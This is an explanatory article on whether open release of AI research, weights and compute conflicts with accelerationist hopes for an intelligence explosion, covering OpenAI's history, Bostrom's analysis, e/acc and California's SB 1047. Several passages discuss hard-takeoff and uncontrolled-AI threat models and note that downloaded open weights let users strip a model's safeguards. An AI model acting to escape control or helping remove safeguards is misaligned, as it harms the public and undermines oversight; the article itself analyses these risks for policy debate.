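# Open access to AI research and compute, and whether it conflicts with accelerationist hopes for a singularity

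## What openness, accelerationism and the singularity mean here

Open access to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting people outside the organisation that builds an AI system obtain the research behind it, its software or the system itself. Many supporters also want to share compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and so change the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Some people hope to reach that point as soon as possible, and some of them also campaign for open access because they think progress is faster when more people can contribute. Others who want speed think open access takes resources from the companies doing the work, or helps rivals.

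Whether the two aims conflict depends partly on which parts of an AI model developers publish, since they can publish any part without the rest.

### The parts of a model that a developer can open

A modern AI model is built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the training data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting on openness at Columbia University, sorts what a developer can release into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the huge collection used for the first round of training and smaller ones for later tuning and testing. The code includes separate programs for preparing data, training the model and running it. Developers can also release their research findings, in papers and technical reports that describe what they tried and what worked.

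Research findings let a competent team try a method on its own model. Training code saves that team the work of rebuilding the method, and training data lets it examine what the original model learned from. Weights are the trained model itself, so anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and train it further on new material, which is called fine-tuning. They can also remove its safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or let its developer detect and stop misuse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all.

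DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is open in only some of these respects. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek published the model's weights and training methods but not its training data. Anyone can therefore run R1, alter it and imitate its training, but nobody outside the company can check exactly what it learned from or repeat the training to get the same model.

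The term "open-weight" exists because of releases like these. In ordinary software, "open source" implies that the public can see and reuse everything needed to build the program. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the phrase "open source" for AI because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. They also stress that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Once copies are in circulation, a licence that forbids some use is hard to enforce.

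Developers can copy some of a closed model's capabilities through distillation, in which they send the model many questions, collect the answers, and train their own model to answer in a similar way. This requires no access to the closed model's weights, code or data. Distillation is one way for open-weight developers to shorten the open-model lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one.

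Compute is harder to share than papers or model weights, which any number of people can use at once and which cost almost nothing to copy. While a chip is running one team's experiment, no other team can use it. Opening a model therefore does little for people who have nothing to run it on. Smith and colleagues observe that scarce compute limits who can take part even when code and models are open, and concentrates influence among the few who have it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on open models that many people lack the compute to fine-tune such models or experiment on them at scale.

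### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

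Good left one step of the argument implicit. Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Despite the word "self", the term covers a system that builds an entirely new model as well as one that edits its own files. Recursive self-improvement can also begin before any machine outperforms everyone at everything. Ord includes cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is the more dramatic outcome, in which recursive self-improvement makes progress faster and faster.

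The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay, reproduced in The Decoder's *The coming technological singularity*. He traced the term to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge thought the essence of the singularity was intelligence greater than human. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a quantity that grows without limit in a finite time, but an intelligence explosion could transform the world without such growth.

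Good showed, at most, that a sufficiently clever machine could improve on itself. He did not show how large each improvement would be, how long it would take or what it would cost, and most of the present dispute is about these questions. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

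Chan and colleagues name four things that could hold the loop back. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some take time, such as training runs that last three months or more. They still judge that an explosion is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

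*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models in research, describes an experiment in which the company gave a group of AI agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

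The other experiment was more demanding. Researchers took questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, had AI agents investigate them from scratch, and asked the scientists to grade the work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the agents could build the necessary software but failed badly at the rest, continuing with approaches that had plainly stopped working. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because the agents did well when they had a score to measure their progress and poorly when they had to judge for themselves what was worth testing. Nobody has settled how much AI research can be scored in this way, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) reports no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off.

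### Expecting an explosion and wanting one

A person can predict an intelligence explosion without hoping for one. In 1965 Good did both, but by 1998 Good still expected the explosion and no longer wanted it. The 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People who quote the paper tend to leave out its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. In a 1998 biographical note for an award ceremony, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat recovered the note from Good's former assistant and describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

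Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a present-day example. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said there was a better than even chance that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. Yet he also co-wrote Anthropic's account, which states that slowing the technology down would probably be good if it could be done effectively.

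An accelerationist wants AI progress to be as fast as possible. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, describes the best-known variety, effective accelerationism, as the view that technological stagnation is a greater danger than uncontrolled advance. An accelerationist need not expect a singularity, since someone can want faster medical progress and cheaper energy without believing that AI will ever run its own research. The question of openness is most pressing for accelerationists who expect a singularity and welcome it.

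People combine views about speed and openness in different ways. The investor Marc Andreessen wants both. In a 2023 essay summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen urged companies to build AI aggressively and governments to let open-source AI spread without barriers. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) supports open models but doubts that an explosion is coming, because the research AI can automate is too narrow, extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and AI can do little about resource shortages. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, has called since 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

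| Position | Holder | On openness | On speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fast | Marc Andreessen | Let open-source AI spread without barriers | Build aggressively |
| Closed and fast | Anthropic, by its conduct | Keeps the weights of its Claude models closed | Gives AI a growing share of its research; would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same |
| Open, and sceptical of an explosion | Lambert | Supports open models | Expects AI to help sustain progress as costs rise, without an explosion |
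| Closed and slow | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Would cap the compute anyone may use for training | Halt large training runs everywhere |

Anthropic is an imperfect fit for its row in the table because it works fast and in private but says it would accept a slower pace under the right conditions. The label describes what the company does, which may not be what it would prefer. The table also uses "closed" for different policies, since Anthropic withholds weights while Yudkowsky would restrict the machines.

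### Three questions to ask of openness

Openness could affect how fast AI progresses, whether dangerous capability spreads, and who ends up with the most advanced systems. The last two matter even to an accelerationist who might otherwise care only about speed, because an accident or a monopoly could spoil the future that faster progress was meant to bring.

Openness can speed up AI research because published work saves others from repeating it, and open weights let people experiment who could never afford to train a large model. CSET describes a less obvious effect that could slow research down. Customers who can use a good open model for free may stop paying for closed ones, which leaves developers with less revenue and investors with less reason to fund the next expensive model. Openness could therefore speed up the work that follows a discovery while reducing the spending that makes discoveries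 possible.

The main safety concern about releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. A developer that keeps a model closed can watch for requests to help attack computer networks and cut off the user, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The added risk, however, depends on what an attacker could do anyway. Smith and colleagues cite work finding that many harms come from how capable and how available a model is, and closed models are also available to anyone who subscribes. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws that the developer missed.

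An intelligence explosion changes the question of who ends up ahead more than any other. Chan and colleagues fear that a leading state or company could out-think and out-execute everyone who might restrain it, and they suggest that spreading capabilities to others could help preserve those restraints. But Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Suppose that open-weight models trail the most capable systems by six months. If research ran at ten times its present pace throughout those months, the lag would amount to five years of progress at today's rate, so open models could matter less and less even if they never fell more than six months behind.

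One development can therefore get different answers to the three questions. Publication spreads ideas, but an explosion may depend on compute that few people hold. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. An outsider with the same model and a thousandth of the compute would have thousands. Publishing the model would make each worker equally able but would not change the ratio between the two workforces. Misuse is different because it may take only one copy of a model, and running or adjusting a finished model costs far less than training it. An open release could thus speed up research and give many people a dangerous tool without reducing the leading developer's advantage.

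It is uncertain how strongly an intelligence explosion depends on compute. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. An explosion would be easier to start if small experiments can show what will work at large scale, and published ideas would then be more useful to people with modest machines. In that respect, open research would matter most under the same conditions that favour a software-driven singularity, although whoever owns the most chips could still run the most AI researchers.

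## OpenAI's promise of openness and its retreat from it

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 and presented openness as a way to stop any one company from controlling advanced AI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman were co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, was research director. Musk, Altman and other donors committed $1 billion.

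*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a joint interview with Altman and Musk. Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The interviewer, Steven Levy, asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If there were only one extremely powerful AI, he argued, nothing could counteract it when it went wrong or the wrong person got hold of it. Altman was therefore presenting wide access as a safety measure for superhuman AI as well as for the modest systems of 2015.

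In private, the founders were less absolute about openness. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to withhold. That November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later. The draft also said OpenAI would always give away the benefits, a promise it could keep even with a closed model.

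### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's email

Alexander published his post six days after the launch. He thought Altman was worrying about the wrong villain, because anyone who could control a superintelligent AI at all, even a Dr. Evil, would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between two other developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and tests each system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise equal. Alexander hoped the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans, run them on his own supercomputer and finish while Dr. Good is still testing.

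The argument depends on two assumptions, one of which is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. Alexander pointed out that evolution took millions of years to produce the first tool-using hominids, but only tens of thousands more to produce people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had the basic principles, greater intelligence might need little more than larger computers. In a hard takeoff, the many AIs that Altman hoped for would have no time to balance one another.

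The other assumption is that the control problem, getting an AI to do what its designers intend, is difficult. Tests on an AI about as clever as a cow might reveal little about how it would behave once it was cleverer than its testers. Alexander granted that if takeoff is slow and control is easy, the main danger is who owns the AIs, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. He still thought that danger was much smaller than the danger of uncontrolled AI, since governments can regulate or break up a monopoly, and even rule by a single company would be better than extinction.

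On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the post and warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues at OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, including Sutskever's answer.

Sutskever restated Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI that takes off. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because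 it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning but postponed acting on it. In his email, however, he did not address Altman's worry about concentrated power. If OpenAI shares its work while its systems are weak and stops once they are strong, it may become the sole holder of powerful AI that its founders wanted to prevent.

### Bostrom on speed, rivalry and monopoly

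*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first full academic treatment of the question. It circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal the next year. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific insights freely. He did not discuss trained weights as a separate category, so his conclusions apply most directly to research findings and code.

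Bostrom first considered how openness would affect the speed of AI progress. Openness avoids duplicated work but may reduce the revenue for new research, and he could not tell which effect would be larger if a law or a change of custom pushed every developer to be open. He thought a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed progress, because its rivals would still have their own reasons to invest. Even for that case, he cited an economic model in which free innovation displaces so much commercial research that growth slows.

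Whether faster progress is desirable depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year, so if superintelligent AI could greatly reduce that rate, people alive today have a strong reason to want it early. This is close to the accelerationist case for speed. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction, and faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. But Bostrom expected more openness to change the arrival date only modestly, and gave more weight to its effect on competition.

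When every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them are near the front when superintelligence comes within reach. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI works. It can take that time and stay in first place if its lead is a year, but not if its lead is a month. The more close rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without controls. The same pressure discourages any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that by sharing its results, OpenAI made it easier for others to become close competitors of DeepMind, some of whom might care less about safety.

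Closer competition also makes a monopoly less likely, which Bostrom counted in openness's favour. Openness helps small groups if ordinary computers are powerful enough for AI and only an idea is missing. If AI instead needs very large computers, sharing the algorithms shifts influence towards those who can afford the machines, mostly governments and rich companies.

Bostrom supported the second claim with a simple model. Suppose an AI requires *k* separate ideas and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding any one of them in a given period. The chance of finding them all is *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers has a higher probability of finding each idea, *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a chance of *q*^*k* of finding them all. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed, a ratio that grows quickly with the number of ideas. If *p* is 1% and the group has 100 members,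 *q* is about 63%. When three ideas are missing, the lone researcher has one chance in a million and the group about one in four. If other people have published two of the three, the lone researcher's chance rises to 1% and the group's to 63%. Publication raises both chances but reduces the ratio between them from about 255,000 to 63.

Bostrom doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same published code may produce systems with the same flaw, and even if the AIs did check one another, people might not remain in charge. A world with many independent powers would also be in danger if some future weapon were cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. He concluded that, for someone mainly concerned with human extinction, closer competition was probably harmful overall.

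His verdicts differ from one kind of openness to another because each kind gives rivals something different:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Good in the near term, risky close to advanced AI | Spreads useful methods, but removes the lead that a careful developer needs |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | Careless developers can use them too, and outsiders may notice dangers that the builders overlook |
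| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may make rivals hurry |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued in *Clopen AI* that papers and data matter more to research than code does. She also considered them less dangerous, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description, while anyone with enough compute can run finished code. She suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines an advanced AI's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them.

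Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, which was Sutskever's plan. He thought it could work because early findings would probably have spread anyway by the time superintelligence was close. But a developer who remains free to close cannot credibly promise to share the final result, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

### From publishing research to withholding it

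Within two years, OpenAI's growing need for compute gave it a second reason to close. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from the best people and that large computer clusters played "a less important role". But emails that OpenAI released in December 2024 show that by June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

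The non-profit could not pay for that. In a post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said it needed billions of dollars a year, but the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit.

OpenAI's public commitments changed over the same period. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that it had dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from the 2018 filing. In its charter, also from 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. Bostrom had recommended much the same division.

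OpenAI first held back a prominent model in February 2019. It described GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive material. It then released larger versions in stages, which gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for harm. Having found no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full weights that November.

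When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld research findings as well as the model's weights. The GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI's early policy of sharing had been a mistake.

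In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model on biology and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI kept the training data private, and two days later it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model.

### What compute does to the 2016 argument

Alexander has since corrected part of his objection. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he explains that he and other early critics did not yet know about compute and scaling, and had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak. In that picture, anyone who had the algorithm would have been a frontier developer. Alexander says that a person who downloads an open-weight model in 2026 can use it but cannot improve upon it.

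This is slightly too strong, since people do fine-tune open-weight models to improve them at particular tasks. But few organisations have the compute to turn one into a rival to the best closed models. Some people expected this from the start. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander's original post by arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing.

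The correction weakens Sutskever's version of the argument less. His unscrupulous developer already had an overwhelming amount of hardware, and Alexander's Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer. A hobbyist lacks the compute to cause a hard takeoff, but a large company or a government could still combine its own machines with someone else's published discoveries. Research findings therefore pose a greater risk of a hard takeoff than the 2026 debate about weights might suggest, because the organisations best able to exploit a new training method already own large clusters. Weights matter more for misuse. On Sutskever's reasoning, OpenAI had a better case for keeping GPT-4's training method secret than for withholding a weaker model's weights.

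If small experiments proved enough for progress at the frontier, the 2015 objection would regain most of its strength, and Bostrom's lone researcher would be a serious contender.

Alexander is now neutral on open weights. He estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the closed ones, which would give leading developers some time to prepare if they had learned to control their own systems. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but prefers that no one restrict them until they cause visible harm. He also sees a real benefit in them, because downloading the weights is the only way a user can truly own an AI, without a company that can change the terms.

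### The case for the first view, and the charge of commercial secrecy

The case for OpenAI's original position is stronger than its founders' later conduct suggests. Bostrom thought outside researchers might be especially useful for safety, because builders can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. The worry about concentrated power has also grown with the company. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Altman testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that OpenAI was started partly because no one person, however well-intentioned, should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He was explaining why he had refused Musk control, but the same reasoning applies to a company that keeps its best models to itself.

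Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning openness to make money. In his complaint, he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). His lawyer argued in court that OpenAI abandoned open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and instead "enriched investors and insiders" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The 2015 announcement supports this reply, since it only encouraged researchers to publish. But what Altman told Levy in a joint interview with Musk was much closer to a promise.

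Sutskever gave the safety reason for closing in January 2016, more than a year before OpenAI concluded it needed billions of dollars, so the company did not invent that reason later to please investors. But he never specified how close to advanced AI the laboratory should be before it stopped sharing, and by the time it stopped describing its main models in detail, it had a large commercial interest in withholding those details. His remark to The Verge is the best direct evidence that commerce was the stronger motive in 2023.

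According to KTVU, OpenAI's side said at the trial that the company had formally dropped its "open source" mission to avoid accelerating competitors. That reason is compatible with either a safety motive or a commercial one, because a lead over competitors gives a developer time for safety work and also lets it charge more.

The verdict did not settle the dispute, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The most damaging document, a journal entry that Brockman wrote in November 2017, concerned OpenAI's commitment to non-profit status, not to openness. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim that commitment if it meant to change its legal form within months.

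The discovery that AI needed enormous compute weakened the safety case for secrecy, because it made a stranger less likely to start a takeoff with a published model. It also strengthened the commercial case, because it made OpenAI dependent on investors. An accelerationist might conclude that OpenAI had to close its research to get the computers it needed. But the GPT models it trained on those computers use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for anyone to use.

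## How effective accelerationists came to defend open source

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers welcomed it, some criticised it and several asked what it was. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer whose start-up, Extropic, designs chips for AI. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wants AGI to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single company or government. The movement's founding texts are mostly about growth, and it took up open-source AI later.

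### The argument from physics and markets

Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from thermodynamics. Living things capture usable energy and turn it into heat, and they hold that the universe favours arrangements of matter that do this well. They treat evolution, intelligence, companies and states as successively better ways of finding and using energy. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards the organisations that make most use of them. The aim of e/acc is to speed this process towards its limit, which they call the "technocapital singularity". This covers the growth of a whole civilisation, so it is broader than an intelligence explosion, though they do expect intelligence to move into machines.

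The physics supports much less than this. Jezos and bayeslord rely on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a theorem that compares a process with its own reverse. A process that gives off a lot of heat is exponentially less likely to run backwards than forwards. This does not mean that the processes that give off the most heat are the most likely to happen, or that anyone ought to help them along. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates the second point with a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

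Jezos and bayeslord's case against central control does not depend on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators have incomplete information about a chaotic system and must reduce it to models simple enough for people to understand. Information also degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and if someone corrupts the few people at the top, the whole system fails. They therefore want many competing organisations that are free to try different things.

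They support this with Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness within it. Suppose two groups of companies each hold half of an industry, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 30%. The average growth rate starts at 20% and rises by roughly one percentage point a year, which is the variance (0.1² = 0.01), because the faster group's share of the industry keeps growing. If both groups grew by 20%, the average would stay at 20%.

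The example also shows a problem for e/acc. Unless new competitors keep appearing, the faster group ends up with almost the whole industry and the variance disappears. Open research and open weights can help new competitors enter by letting them start close to the leaders. But open weights can also reduce variety if most newcomers build on the same downloaded model.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technological development forward. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" and argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. His list of the movement's "patron saints" begins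 with Jezos and bayeslord.

Andreessen takes his argument for decentralisation from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread among buyers and sellers, so a central planner never has enough of it. Andreessen names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (companies bending regulation to their own advantage) as enemies, along with "existential risk" and "trust and safety", which he regards as slogans of a campaign against technology.

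The manifesto never mentions open-source AI. Its closest line is that anyone with a positive attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute to technology. Andreessen had defended open-source AI in an essay a few months earlier, but he doesn't ask companies to publish anything in either text. He also believes that markets prevent monopolies by themselves. If he is right, accelerationists only need to defend developers' freedom to release models, and need not worry about companies that keep theirs closed.

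### Why Verdon wanted open models

Verdon was less relaxed. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said his movement had been fighting for open-source AI and gave reasons that connect open source to speed.

He compared civilisation's research to a search algorithm. There are a huge number of possible ways to build an AI system, and more people searching can cover more of them. He wanted "every hacker", graduate student and child in a basement to have access to AI systems and help look for better designs.

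His other argument was about resilience. Quantum computers are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it. Verdon wanted AI development to be resilient in the same way. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, and the company had nearly collapsed before he returned. Verdon thought this showed the risk of letting a handful of people control something important. He was even more afraid that large companies and the government would form an AI cartel, and he called for a "separation of AI and state".

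Verdon also argued that no company can dominate the market if open models trail the leading companies by only a little. He did not think access to models was enough, because the world depends on one dominant designer of AI chips (Nvidia), one main manufacturer (TSMC) and one maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines (ASML). He presented the new kind of hardware from his company Extropic as a way to avoid relying on these companies, so he also had a commercial interest in the argument.

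The search argument is plausible for ideas that people can test with little compute, and weaker for ideas whose value only becomes clear in a very large training run. Verdon relied on the market for safety. He thought that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers would then avoid unreliable products. Liability and customer pressure give a company good reason to make its chatbot dependable, but they do little about someone who downloads a model to do harm, because that person is not looking for a safe product and may never be found.

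### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Accelerationists campaigned against it alongside academics and start-ups who cared about open models but had no interest in the movement's ideas about thermodynamics.

The final text applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. No open-weight model of the time had used that much computation. Meta's biggest, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the new version only if the work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible.

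Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or substantially help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, pay for yearly audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

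Open-weight developers objected most to the shutdown duty and to their responsibility for modified copies. They could not shut down copies that other people were running on their own machines, so Wiener amended the duty to cover only copies under the developer's control. The objection about modified copies remained. A user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care against what the altered model could do. This duty of care was a greater burden for open-weight developers because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

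The bill's supporters could reply that this reflects a real difference in risk. If a model could help kill thousands of people once someone removes its safeguards, publishing its weights is hard to call careful. The opponents' better argument was that "reasonable care" had no settled meaning for AI, so a company's lawyers might advise against any open release above the threshold, even a harmless one. More models would also have crossed the threshold as training budgets grew.

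Andreessen's firm, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former Speaker of the House Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed but still campaigned alongside Meta, so the companies did not divide according to how open they were.

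SB 1047 would have put a burden on releasing the weights of the largest models. It would also have begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give more compute to researchers and start-ups working at a much smaller scale, though the bill's opponents seldom mentioned this.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the case for open weights.

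### Whether safety advocates created their own opposition

Some people who know both camps think safety advocates brought much of this opposition on themselves. They say e/acc was a loose group of anonymous Twitter users until safety advocates began to attack open-source AI, and that these attacks gave it an enemy and did more than anything else to make it an organised political force. As evidence, they point to e/acc flags that adapt the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to computer chips, and to libertarians with no interest in internet memes who sided with the accelerationists over SB 1047. Sceptics answer that people who want AGI as fast as possible would have organised against any serious regulation.

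The dates count against the strong version of the claim. In July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* was already criticising over-regulation and the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. That was before ChatGPT, and well before anyone proposed a law that would restrict open weights. The flags are also weaker evidence than they seem. They are about confiscating chips, so they suggest that proposals to limit compute angered people, but they are little evidence of anger at proposals to limit open models.

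The evidence better supports a weaker version of this claim. Open source does not appear in the founding notes, but by the end of 2023 Verdon was presenting it as a cause the movement had long fought for. In between, prominent people had called for a pause on large training runs and for government licences to build advanced models. Threats to open models gave e/acc allies whom its philosophy would not have attracted, such as university researchers who depend on freely available model weights.

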